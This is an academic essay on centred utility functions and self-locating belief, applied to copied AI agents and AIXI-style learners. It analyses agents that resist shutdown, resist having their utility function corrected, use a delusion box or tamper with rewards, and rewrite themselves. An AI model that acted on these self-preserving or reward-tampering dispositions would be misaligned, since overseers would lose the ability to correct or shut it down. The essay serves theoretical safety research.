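Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, argues that principles like Elga's usually confuse uncertainty, where one has no basis for a number, with risk, where one has known odds, and that they give incoherent results in some paradoxical cases. Infinite populations raise a further problem. *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* (2026) considers a cosmology in which infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains, which form by chance fluctuation, share one's evidence. Giving each predicament equal credence doesn't settle how likely one is to be a Boltzmann brain in that case. The example of the copies requires a much weaker assumption than Elga's principle, though. If a copy's credence in being A is p, its expected utility is 1 − p before it learns that it is A and 0 afterwards, so it falls for any p below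 1.

A defender of world utility functions might answer that utilities are meant to guide choices, and so far the copies have only received news. So suppose the operator tells each copy which one it is and lets both vote on which to delete.

| | Operator deletes A | Operator deletes B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of u for copy A | 0 | 1 |
| Value of u for copy B | 1 | 0 |

The copies share one centred utility function but rank the two worlds in opposite orders. When S-17 and S-18 fought over a power supply, a defender could point out that they had different acts available. Here both copies can choose between the same two votes and know the same facts about the world. If they shared a world utility function, they would vote alike or both be indifferent.

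In *De Se Attitudes and Action*, Ninan (2019) develops a human example from Perry with the same structure. Al and Betty are hiking when a bear begins to chase Al. Both know this and want the bear to leave. Al has a reason to roll up in a ball, while Betty, in Perry's version, runs to get help. Neither is confused about who anybody is, so the case isn't a Frege puzzle like the one about the shopper looking for Clark Kent.

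The defender can still predict the votes by giving A a world utility function that rewards A's survival and B another that rewards B's. Lewis's argument about belief bears on this proposal. He takes from Perry the case of Heimson, a madman who believes that he is David Hume, and supposes that Heimson's head matches Hume's in every way relevant to what he believes. Lewis thinks that the two then believe the same thing, and that Hume is right and Heimson wrong because only Hume has the property they both ascribe to themselves. If we described their beliefs as different, the description would depend on something outside their heads and would be a poor guide to what goes on inside them. The argument is even more natural for A and B, which run the same code. If each copy had its own world utility function, an engineer reading that code couldn't tell what either of them wanted without also checking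 which room it was in.

Giving each copy a utility function that refers to it by name also fails if the copies don't know their names. Suppose the operator picks a copy at random and asks it, on its screen, whether to delete the copy reading the question or the other one. The chosen copy has a credence of 0.5 that it is A. The centred function assigns 1 to answering "the other one" and 0 to answering "this one". But whichever answer the copy gives, A and B are equally likely to be the one deleted, so a world utility function that depends only on which copy survives gives both answers the same expected utility, however strongly it favours A.

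The defender can fall back on a description and reward the worlds in which the copy that read the question survives. This gives the right answer for the reader. Unfortunately the other copy, running the same program, then also wants the reader to survive, at its own expense. A new description would fix that too, and the next situation would probably call for another. (Stuart Armstrong took up the further question of whether agents that expect to be copied would keep such preferences.)

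### When an ordinary function is enough

Most agents don't face duplicates of themselves, and for many of them the centre makes no difference to anything they do. We can see why by splitting the expected utility formula into two steps:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{w} P_A(w) \sum_{(i,t)} P_A(i,t \mid w)\,u(w,i,t)$$

The inner sum is the average value of the places that the agent might occupy in world w, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If the agent is certain of its place in w, one place gets all the weight, and the average is just the value of that place. So we can define

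$$U(w) = u(w,i,t)$$

with i and t held fixed, and U is an ordinary world utility function that recommends exactly the same acts as u. *Unique centers* makes a parallel point about belief. If no world contains more than one place where one might be, "it is raining" can be translated into "it is raining wherever and whenever someone has such-and-such experiences", and nothing gets lost in translation. A lone robot that knows its serial number and has a working clock can thus want to survive without any centred worlds. If the view that ordinary worlds are enough is a view about robots like this one, it is correct.

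When an agent is uncertain about its place in a world, the inner sum still yields a number for each world, but that number changes as the agent learns who it is. In the first copy example, it goes from 0.5 to 0 for the same world. In the standard model, evidence is supposed to change only an agent's probabilities. A designer who used the inner sum as a world utility function would have to rewrite the agent's values every time evidence changed its beliefs about who it is.

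Centres also help a designer who wants to install one specification in many machines. Suppose each of a thousand machines should protect itself. The designer can write a single centred function, and each machine i that knows its identity will act on its own world function, U(w) = u(w, i, t). Without centres, the designer needs a thousand functions, each naming a different machine, because machines that shared a function naming S-17 would all protect S-17.

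Time matters even to an agent that always knows who and when it is. Lewis looks forward to finishing graduate admissions on a Wednesday evening, when he will sit by the fire and think "Thank goodness that's over!" He will be pleased to be located after the chore. He won't be especially pleased to live in a world in which it ends on that date, since he has known that all along, including on days when he was miserable.

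A centred desire to survive can give an agent a reason to go back on its own choices. Suppose a machine cares only about running during the next 24 hours, and knows the date. On Monday night its operator offers it a choice between running on Tuesday and then being off for good, and being off on Tuesday and then running for a year. It chooses the first. By Tuesday night, Tuesday no longer counts, so the machine prefers the option it turned down and has a reason to break the agreement. Its preferences on the two nights conflict, as those of copies A and B do, although its centred function is the same and it isn't confused about anything on either night.

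Not every function that mentions the present causes such reversals. If the machine values every day it will run from now on, each day that passes lowers the value of all the worlds still open to it by the same amount, so its choices don't change. On both Monday and Tuesday, it would prefer the year of running.

A centred function can also express a desire not to be modified, and more simply than a world function can. Let u(w, i, t) be 1 if i keeps the utility program it has at t, and 0 otherwise. This function refers to whatever program the marked individual has at the marked time, so it doesn't need to contain its own text, and Kleene's construction is unnecessary.

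The centred desire does behave differently after a modification. Suppose engineers turn a book-loving agent into a book-burning one but leave its values about modification unchanged. If the agent's desire is to keep Monday's program, specified by name, the book burner wants to be changed back. If the desire is centred, the book burner wants to keep the program it has now, so it resists being changed back for the same reason it resisted the first change.

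### Worlds without oneself

Lewis's theory can account for some odd desires, such as his example of wanting to be a poached egg. There is no possible world in which David Lewis is a poached egg, so as a desire about worlds it would be a desire for nothing at all. Lewis can instead treat it as a desire for a property that plenty of eggs have. But Nolan (2005) pointed out in *Selfless Desires* that the theory can't handle the wish never to have existed, even though the person who has that wish might never have existed.

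A centred function can represent the wish to cease to exist. The wish corresponds to the set of possible individuals that don't exist after a certain time, and the function can give them high or low values. If a machine doesn't survive shutdown, then shutdown is ceasing to exist in this sense, so a centred function can represent both the desire to be shut down and the desire not to be. But the wish never to have existed would correspond to the set of possible individuals that are absent from their own worlds, and there are none. In terms of u, a world without the agent contains no place to mark as the agent's. Nolan considers adding impossible individuals who both do and do not exist in their worlds, but the wish would then be for something impossible, even though there are many possible worlds in which the person wishing doesn't exist.

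One might doubt that anybody wishes never to have existed, since nobody who has this wish can satisfy it. Lewis once wondered how another unfulfillable desire could show itself in his thought or action at all. Nolan replies that this wish could explain why somebody resents their parents, or pays a charlatan who claims that his time machine can erase people from history. It could also follow from a more general desire. A person who hates all intelligent life and works to prevent more of it may well wish that she had never existed either.

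He imagines someone, Sadsack, who wants most of all not to exist. Sadsack may be irrational, but we can understand him and predict some of what he will do. If he has to exist, he would like to be left alone. He can also have preferences about worlds he isn't in, such as that the Axis powers lose the Second World War there.

These last preferences are the more serious problem, because nearly everybody has them. Nolan compares two worlds in which he was never conceived. In one, his parents stay together and live happily, though they discover that they can't have children. In the other, kidnappers separate them and torture them to death. He much prefers the first world. A function that assigns values only to places he might occupy gives neither world a value, so it can't represent this preference.

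Lewis had noticed how his theory treats unselfish desires and didn't seem to mind. He compared a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, to a snob who would like to live in a better part of town. Both want to be located somewhere good, the crusader among possible worlds and the snob in ordinary space. Lewis hoped the comparison would improve the snob's reputation more than it harmed the crusader's.

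Nolan thinks that it gets the crusader wrong. Wanting there to be no avoidable suffering is different from wanting not to be in a world that contains any, which he calls "cosmic squeamishness". The squeamish person can be perfectly calm about a world full of massacres as long as she was never born into it. Nolan guesses that she would also be more likely than the crusader to accept a way to avoid all contact with the poor and uneducated.

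A Lewisian could try to minimize the difference by considering a person's whole state of mind instead of one attitude at a time. This is plausible for beliefs, because a rational person is certain that she exists. If she believes that snow is white, she also believes that she lives in a world where snow is white, so the two descriptions apply to the same people. Nolan denies that the same holds for desires. Two people might value every world that contains them in the same way and still disagree about whether, if they didn't exist, an Axis victory would be worse than an Axis defeat.

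A better defence of the theory is to concede all this but question whether it affects any decision. An agent that is deciding whether to allow its shutdown knows that it exists. Every outcome it can bring about is a world that contains it at some time, and u assigns a value to each of them. Nolan accepts that Lewis's simpler model will do for many purposes, but he thinks that theories of desire should also get right what people regret and celebrate, which helps to predict what they do. He also describes some peculiar choices, such as that of a humanitarian who hallucinates that God is offering her a prize in exchange for her erasure from all of history. Whether she accepts will surely depend on whether the prize is universal happiness or an Axis victory. For a machine that isn't hallucinating, the objection doesn't affect the decision about shutdown.

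### Letting the absent agent count

Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, traces the problem to the natural-seeming assumption that a world satisfies Sadsack's desire only if Sadsack has the desired property in that world. If a thing has to exist in a world to have properties there, then no world can satisfy Sadsack's desire not to exist. One could deny that having properties requires existence, or hold that everything exists in every world and that Sadsack really wants not to be concrete. Turner prefers to leave the metaphysics alone and change the account of when a world satisfies a desire.

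Turner borrows a distinction from the philosopher Kit Fine. Suppose that the claim "Leibniz doesn't exist" has Leibniz himself as a part, so that the claim doesn't exist in worlds without Leibniz. Then it can't be true *in* such a world, because it would have to exist there. It can still be true *at* that world, if we compare the claim with that world from outside. Turner applies the same distinction to properties. Sadsack has the property of non-existence at every world that lacks him, but not in any world.

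On Turner's account, someone has a property at a world if combining the person with the property gives a proposition that is true at that world. Sadsack and non-existence combine into the proposition that Sadsack doesn't exist, which is true at many worlds. One might object that this proposition describes Sadsack as being a certain way, namely non-existent, and so requires him to exist. Turner isn't sure what to make of this objection, but he suggests that the object of Sadsack's desire could instead be a function that takes any individual x to the proposition that it is not the case that x exists. If such a function shouldn't be called a property, he is happy to give up the word.

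Turner writes about whether a desire is satisfied, not about how much utility a world has, but his fallback extends easily to numbers. A utility specification becomes a rule that takes an individual and a time and returns a complete world utility function:

$$(i,t) \;\mapsto\; U_{i,t}(w)$$

Each of these functions is defined for every world, including those without i. For worlds that contain i, the value is u(w, i, t) as before. Copies A and B still share one rule, but it returns a different function for each, so they still vote against each other. Nolan can also prefer the world in which his parents live happily without him.

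The repair raises a problem that Lewis had partly avoided. To ask what a world without i is like for i, we need to know which worlds lack i. Lewis held that each individual inhabits only one world and has counterparts in others, which are the individuals there that resemble it closely enough. He thought that whatever depended on this relation was vague, though this didn't worry him much. For software the vagueness is considerable. There may be no good answer to whether A or B would have been missing if the operator had started one copy instead of two.

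Neil Feit defends Lewis's theory at book length. According to *Belief about the Self*, a review of his 2008 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, on this theory Fred believes that he has a cold if and only if he ascribes to himself the property of having a cold. Feit maintains that the theory can accommodate both cases in the objection, the wish never to have existed and preferences about worlds without oneself, and that his answer is more plausible than the alternatives. In a related dispute about well-being, he holds that a person has a well-being level of zero in worlds where she never exists. There he relies on an idea close to Turner's, that a proposition about a person can be true at a world containing neither her nor the proposition. His critics ask how anyone can have any level of well-being in a world where she has no intrinsic properties.

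Even if a fixed zero works for well-being, it wouldn't be enough for desire. If u gave 0 to every world without the agent, Sadsack could rank never having existed above a life worth −5. But he couldn't prefer a world without him where the Axis loses to one where it wins, because both would score 0.

So the absent agent needs different numbers for different worlds. A simple way to provide them, without deciding who is missing from where, is to add one extra point for each world, written (w, –), which stands for w being the actual world and no one in it being me. Sadsack gives these points his highest values, and he can give a higher value to the ones where the Axis loses. Decisions stay as they were, because an agent that is certain that it exists gives every such point a probability of 0, and the point drops out of the sum. (In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, an outcome with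 probability 0 has no defined desirability at all. Nolan mentions several repairs and considers them easy.)

The extra points fail for preferences that link the absent agent to particular people. Suppose that S-17 works for Ann and S-18 works for Bob, and that they share a centred function by which each wants its own operator to do well, even in a world where nobody built the machine. If nobody built either of them, and Ann thrives but Bob doesn't, S-17 should like that world better than S-18 does. But the world has only one extra point, so the function gives it only one number, and with no marked individual, nothing determines whether "my operator" means Ann or Bob. Nolan's preference about his own parents has the same structure. Turner's rule gets both cases right because it first identifies the agent who has the desire, S-17 or S-18, and then evaluates the world from which that agent is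 missing.

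## The view that utility belongs on the agent's own history

Turner's rule still assigns utility to whole worlds, but much of the mathematical theory of AI doesn't. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can. Its utility depends only on its *history*, the sequence of its actions and the *percepts* (observations and rewards) it receives. Such an agent can prefer to stay on without having any concept of itself.

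### Counting only what arrives

The standard idealised learner of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Suppose the agent has the history h and is about to take step t. The value of its planned actions is

$$V = \sum_{k \ge t}\ \sum_{e_{t:k}} \gamma_k\, r_k\, \nu(e_{t:k} \mid h, a_{t:k})$$

For each future step k, and each sequence of percepts e the agent might have received by then, the formula multiplies the reward r at step k by the probability of that sequence given the agent's actions a. The weight γ makes later rewards count for less. AIXI doesn't know its environment, so for ν it uses a mixture of all the environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. Each gets the weight $2^{-K}$, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments count for more. No computer could run AIXI exactly.

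The formula doesn't mention the agent, but it counts only rewards that arrive on the agent's own input channel. If two robots run this program, each works for the rewards on its own channel, much as copies A and B each voted for their own survival. History-based utility is therefore a special case of centred utility. The function assigns a number to each place in a world based only on the history there, so two places with the same complete history must get the same number.

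The restriction matters most for what happens after shutdown. Suppose a chess robot gets a reward of 1 for each game it wins, and a successor would win more games. The robot gets no reward for the successor's wins, so it resists shutdown, just like the earlier agent that valued only its own running. Yet this robot values running only as a means to reward. The test with a successor can't distinguish the two agents, because no other system can earn reward for the robot.

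AIXI also has no way to represent its own hardware. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call it a Cartesian dualist and repeat a common comparison with a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite how it chooses actions. It can therefore represent shutdown, as percepts that stop coming, but not modification.

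Copies are a problem too. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if another AIXI is part of the environment, the true environment may not be among AIXI's hypotheses. And when AIXI is unsure which of two copies it is, it has to treat this as uncertainty about which program is producing its percepts. One program might go silent at noon while the other continues. That is enough to predict rewards, but the thought "I am A" has dropped out. (Whether agents would keep preferences of this kind once people can copy them is a separate problem.)

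"The agent's own history" is ambiguous for a physical machine, which has to store that history somewhere. Orseau and Ring observe in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can alter it. The designer therefore has to decide whether utility depends on what the agent did and saw or on what its memory now contains.

### The delusion box

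History-based utility doesn't have to consist of rewards. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) compares four agents modelled on AIXI that assign utility to a history in different ways. Ring and Orseau first gave each agent a *delusion box*, a device between the environment and the agent's inputs that the agent can program to change what it observes. They then also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code.

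| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? | What it does if its code is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest percept | Yes, to set every reward to 1 | Acts like an agent that only wants to keep its code |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal | Yes, to fake those observations | Depends on the goal; it may find a safe place first |
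| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its inputs predictable | Protects its code, but the box blinds it to danger |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | Not consistently | Protects its code so that it can keep learning |

The reward-seeking agent can start using the box without being certain that it exists. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it starts at the latest when it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds for an average reward of 0.5. The knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone, because observations it has written itself can't teach it about the environment. For the other three agents, Bill Hibbard suggests computing utility from the agent's model of the environment instead of from its raw observations, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box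 and Model-Based Utility Functions*.

A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box faces a threat only if the environment can rewrite its code. Ring and Orseau compare this agent with a *survival agent*, which gets utility 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that the two behave identically under some special conditions. The agent must already know how its environment works. Its code must be able to change only into a "simpleton" that repeats one action forever and sets the box to output 0. The agent must also see the true reward alongside the altered one, so that using the box doesn't hide any danger from it.

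Under these conditions, the original code always sets the reward to 1, and the simpleton never does. So the agent receives a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is also when the survival agent gets its utility. The two utility functions agree at every step, so the two agents choose the same actions. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to converge on the same behaviour, and they think the result extends to real reward-seekers under reasonable circumstances. They present these claims as arguments rather than theorems.

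I think the reward-seeker resists replacement mostly because the new code is a simpleton. If the new code left the box set to 1, the reward-seeker would have no reason to resist, but the survival agent would still resist. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), a companion paper in which the environment can read the agent's code but not change it, introduced a thought experiment that distinguishes the two agents more clearly. In the Simpleton Gambit, as described in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent can get more reward than it could in any other way, but only by making itself unable to do anything except some default action. The survival agent would refuse whatever the reward, but the reward-seeker accepts, so it values its code only as a means to reward.

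The survival agent has its own weakness. An environment could delete the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restore it. If the agent gives this environment a high enough probability, it never tries action 0 again, so it won't find out if the danger later disappears.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI has no percept that means "you have been shut down", but the probabilities it assigns to its possible next percepts may add up to less than 1, and the missing probability could be assigned to such a percept. This can happen because AIXI's hypotheses include programs that at some point stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify and remove all of them. Mathematicians call a probability assignment with this kind of shortfall a *semimeasure*.

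Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret any shortfall from 1 in the total probability of the possible next percepts as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the total is 0.9, the agent estimates a 10 per cent chance of receiving no percept. AIXI's policy chooses an action only after a percept, so if none arrives, the agent never acts again. They prove that a value-maximising agent treats death exactly like entering a permanent state in which every reward is 0. This 0 doesn't have to be written into the agent, because a percept that never arrives adds nothing to the sum in the value formula.

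Suppose an agent can either run for ten more steps, with a reward of 0.3 each, or let its operator shut it down now. Ignoring discounting, running is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3 and shutdown is worth 0, so the agent resists shutdown. If the designer subtracts 0.5 from every reward, each step is worth −0.2, so running is worth −2 and shutdown is still worth 0. The agent now prefers shutdown, although the designer hasn't changed which percepts are better than others.

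A uniform shift in utility would change no choice, but the designer hasn't made one here. The 0.5 comes off once for each step that the agent lives through, so the long history loses 5 and the one that ends at once loses nothing. A shift would be harmless if it also applied to the steps after shutdown:

| Change to the rewards | Ten more steps | Shutdown now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| Subtract 0.5 from each reward received | −2 | 0 |
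| Subtract 0.5 from those and from ten steps of zero reward after shutdown | −2 | −5 |

Martin and colleagues prove the general versions for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, and if every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. These results exclude cases in which every available action is worth 0. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best when they range from −1 to 0. A designer who subtracts 0.5 from the agent's reward at each step to make it hurry may therefore make it prefer being off. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't have this effect, because it leaves 0 unchanged.

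They suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire. An agent that sought its own destruction might destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it became dangerous. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk.

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it does this badly. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely, one that every step carries a 10 per cent chance of death and one that every step is perfectly safe. The hypotheses otherwise predict the same percepts. The probability of surviving ten steps is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, on the first hypothesis and 1 on the second. If the agent survives ten steps, its credence in the dangerous hypothesis therefore falls from 50 per cent to about 26 per cent, and after fifty steps it is about half a per cent. This happens even if the dangerous hypothesis is true, because the only strong evidence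 for it would be the agent's death, after which the agent learns nothing.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of dying goes to zero for the actions it takes, whatever the true chance is. AIXI ends up expecting to live for ever, but it may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, an agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

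### Shutdown or ignorance

The shortfall doesn't have to represent death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that it tends to match an agent's chance of dying. When a hypothesis stops making predictions, they propose, one could treat this as ignorance about what comes next. There are then many probability distributions to consider, one for each way of sharing out the missing probability among possible futures. The agent evaluates each policy by the distribution that is worst for it. (Their mathematical tool for this is the Choquet integral.)

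With rewards that are never negative and can be 0, the two interpretations agree, because the worst future pays nothing and so does death. They can disagree in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous". Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a 50 per cent chance that the interaction ends before the payment arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If a missing percept means death, always taking action 2 is worth

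$$2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \dots\right) = \tfrac23$$

since the weight and the chance of still being alive both halve at every step. The agent takes the safe action.

If a missing percept means ignorance, the worst future still gives a reward of 1 per step, because 1 is the lowest possible reward. Action 2 then guarantees the same value of 1 as action 1, plus an extra reward of 1 at each step the agent survives, which adds 1/3. Its total value is 4/3, so the agent takes the dangerous action. Wyeth and Hutter note only that the value rises above 2/3, but 4/3 follows from their rule.

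Their rule also solves the problem with shifted rewards. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward in a range from 0 to 1 lowers the value of the worst future by 0.5 per step as well. The agent that could run for ten more steps then faces the choice in the bottom row of the earlier table and still prefers to run. So the preference for death over negative rewards depends on treating silence as death, with a fixed value of 0. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that their reading is right in general, and they admit that ignorance by itself doesn't justify assuming the worst.

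The same paper extends AIXI from sums of rewards to a much wider class of utility functions over histories, including histories that end. A designer can therefore assign a utility directly to being shut down after a given history, instead of setting it accidentally by choosing a reward range.

The one condition is that the utility function be continuous, meaning roughly that what happens in the distant future can make only a small difference to utility. Without it, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, pressing a button at step t yields 1 − 1/t once, so the agent should press it eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. The simplest desire to run forever, which assigns 1 to an endless history and 0 to any history that ends, also fails the condition, because two histories can match for a billion steps and still differ in utility by the full 1. A desire to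 run for as long as possible meets the condition if each further step adds less than the one before and the total stays finite.

### Rewriting the utility function

AIXI's actions cannot change how it will choose later, so a theorist studying modification has to add that ability. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) splits each action into two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. The agent can always leave it unchanged.

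They faced the same counting problem that world utility functions have, because a policy takes histories as input and these histories now record the agent's choices of policy. They solved it by letting the agent choose only among policies that have names, such as programs.

Their running example is a chess agent that plays through a text interface. Because of a bug, the agent can submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future, and they compare three ways. *Hedonistic* value functions score each future step by the utility function that the agent will have then. *Ignorant* ones score the future by the current utility function but assume that the current policy will stay in charge. *Realistic* ones also use the current utility function, but they predict the behaviour of whatever policy the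 agent will really have. Suppose the agent now wins 60 per cent of its games, and would win only 10 per cent once it no longer cared about winning. Counting a win as 1, it would expect these values per game:

| Value function | Utility function used | Policy assumed | Keep | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 0.6 | 0.1 |

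The hedonistic agent rewrites itself, and afterwards it might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not mind being shut down at all. The ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself and could ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its utility function alone.

The main theorem shows that if an agent starts with a policy that is optimal by the realistic value function, it will act optimally by its *original* utility function at every step of the history that actually unfolds, even if it rewrites its policy along the way. Suppose the agent were about to adopt a policy that would act suboptimally after some possible percept. It could instead take the same action in the world and keep its original policy, which would do at least as well after every percept and better after this one. Since the agent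 gives every percept a positive probability, keeping the original policy has a higher expected value, so an optimal agent wouldn't adopt the other.

The theorem assumes that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility function depends on which modifications it has made. The agent therefore has no final desire to stay as it is, and it resists being rewritten only for instrumental reasons. It will replace its code with a faster program that chooses equally good actions, a change that the self-referring program built with Kleene's construction would score as a loss. The theorem formalizes Omohundro's argument about goals and makes his conditions explicit. The agent has to foresee what a modification would do and judge the result by its present values.

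"Harmless" here means causing no harm by the standards of the original utility function. If the designers got that function wrong and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its percepts, so the chess agent might leave its utility function alone and hack the program that reports who won.

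### Imperfect optimisers and embedded agents

Perfect optimisation turns out to be essential to the theorem. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that may choose an action whose value is up to ε below the best. After t steps in which it could modify itself, the value it can lose from then on is at most

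$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where γ is now the factor by which each step's utility shrinks relative to the one before. In the worst case, the loss comes close to this limit. Take ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, so that the most an agent can ever expect is 10. At the first step it can lose 0.01. By step 45 it can lose about 1, and by step 67 everything. The cause is discounting. Ruining all of its behaviour from step 67 onwards costs the agent less than 0.01 by its calculations today, so a modification that does this falls within its margin of error.

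Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous. An agent that optimises perfectly, but whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, can lose at most 0.2 with the same discounting, and the possible loss doesn't grow with time. Tětek and colleagues obtain similar results for inaccurate beliefs and wrong discount rates. These are worst cases, so a typical agent may not deteriorate this fast. But the theorem no longer guarantees that a nearly rational agent will keep its goals.

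Later work also revised the view of the ignorant agent, which looked like a mistake in 2016. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) tests the same ideas in a small grid where a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the robot's reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects it, and the robot can also step on two tiles that change the reward function directly. A standard reward-seeker changes the reward function so that both objects are rewarded, and collects both. A realistic agent avoids the user and the tiles and keeps collecting rocks. The ignorant agent, which ignores how its later selves will behave, has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so it ends up collecting diamonds, as intended. Whether designers should want such an agent depends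 on whether they care more about being able to correct the reward function or about protecting it from accidents.

The 2019 paper also splits the assumption about modifications into three, each of which can fail. For example, if others can read an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, the agent may make the change just to see the reaction. A realistic agent can therefore have reasons to change its goals even when it judges everything by its current ones.

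Most of this work still puts the agent outside its environment and adds self-modification as a special kind of action. Some newer models put the agent inside the environment. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute extended AIXI's hypotheses with a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that makes the agent no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its environment can contain another agent like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but the agent has unlimited computing power, so they find it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. They also discuss Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment.

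*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes furthest in making the agent part of its environment, which computes the agent and can modify it. In the paper's most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits in the computation that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The model also lacks the input channel that determined which rewards AIXI counted. Tětek and colleagues point out that without a clear boundary between agent and environment, it may be impossible to define self-modification.

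## Would an agent keep a preference about itself?

As Omohundro argued, agents usually have a reason to keep their goals about the outside world. LessWrong's page on *preference stability* extends the argument to the agents they create. Its example is Clippy, an AI that wants to produce paperclips and so will create other agents only if their utility functions resemble its own.

The point about other agents fails if an agent's goal is its own survival. Suppose S-17 has the de se desire to keep running and builds a robot to guard it. If S-17 copies its own centred utility function into the robot, the robot will guard itself. S-17 does better to give the robot a function that rewards worlds in which S-17 runs. So a selfish agent wants its helpers to have a different utility function from its own, and sometimes it wants its later self to have a different one too.

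### Three ways to build a selfish agent

In the LessWrong post *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai compares three designs for a selfish agent. He hoped they would help explain how selfishness works in humans.

A *perception-based* agent gets its utility from what it perceives, as AIXI does. A *fixed-description* agent has a utility function over worlds that never changes, and its designer has included in it a description detailed enough to identify the agent. A *narrowing* agent has a utility function over worlds that does change. It starts by caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. If it is switched on among a thousand machines and reads the number 17 on its casing, it stops caring about the 999 machines that read something else.

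Dai doubts that humans start out with a fixed description, because people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. He thinks we may be perception-based or narrowing agents, or may have started as one of these and since turned ourselves into fixed-description agents. We would have had a motive to change, because he holds that perception-based and narrowing agents aren't *reflectively consistent*, which means they would rewrite their own values or decision rule if they could.

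### One unit for me or two for my copy

Dai gave a simpler example in a reply to a reader. An operator is about to copy a selfish, perception-based agent. One of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. The agent thinks it is equally likely to end up as either copy.

| Policy | If it becomes the copy that chooses | If it becomes the other copy | Expected value before copying |
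|---|---|---|---|
| Take 1 unit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Give 2 units | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Before the copying, the agent prefers the policy of giving. But the copy that chooses knows which copy it is. Taking is worth 1 to that copy and giving is worth 0, so it takes. The original agent can foresee this, and if it can rewrite itself in time, it should become an agent that will give.

A narrowing agent has the same reason to rewrite itself. Before it is copied, it cares about both future copies because nothing it has observed distinguishes them, and it would rather one copy get 2 units than the other get 1. Once a copy reads on its screen that it is the one to choose, it stops caring about the other copy, which read something different.

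A fixed-description agent doesn't change its mind, whatever the description covers. If the description covers both copies, giving is worth 2 and taking is worth 1, both before and after the copying. If it covers only the copy in the left-hand room, that copy will take when it has the choice and the right-hand copy will give, as the original agent wanted. But the right-hand copy isn't selfish, since it gives up its own unit to benefit the other copy.

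### Omega's coin

The example in Dai's post itself comes from Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a being that never lies and can predict the agent's choices perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the 100 on tails. In advance, the value in dollars of agreeing to pay is

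$$0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950$$

and refusing is worth nothing. In Nesov's story, however, the agent first hears of the game when the coin has already landed tails. Paying now costs it 100 dollars and gains it nothing.

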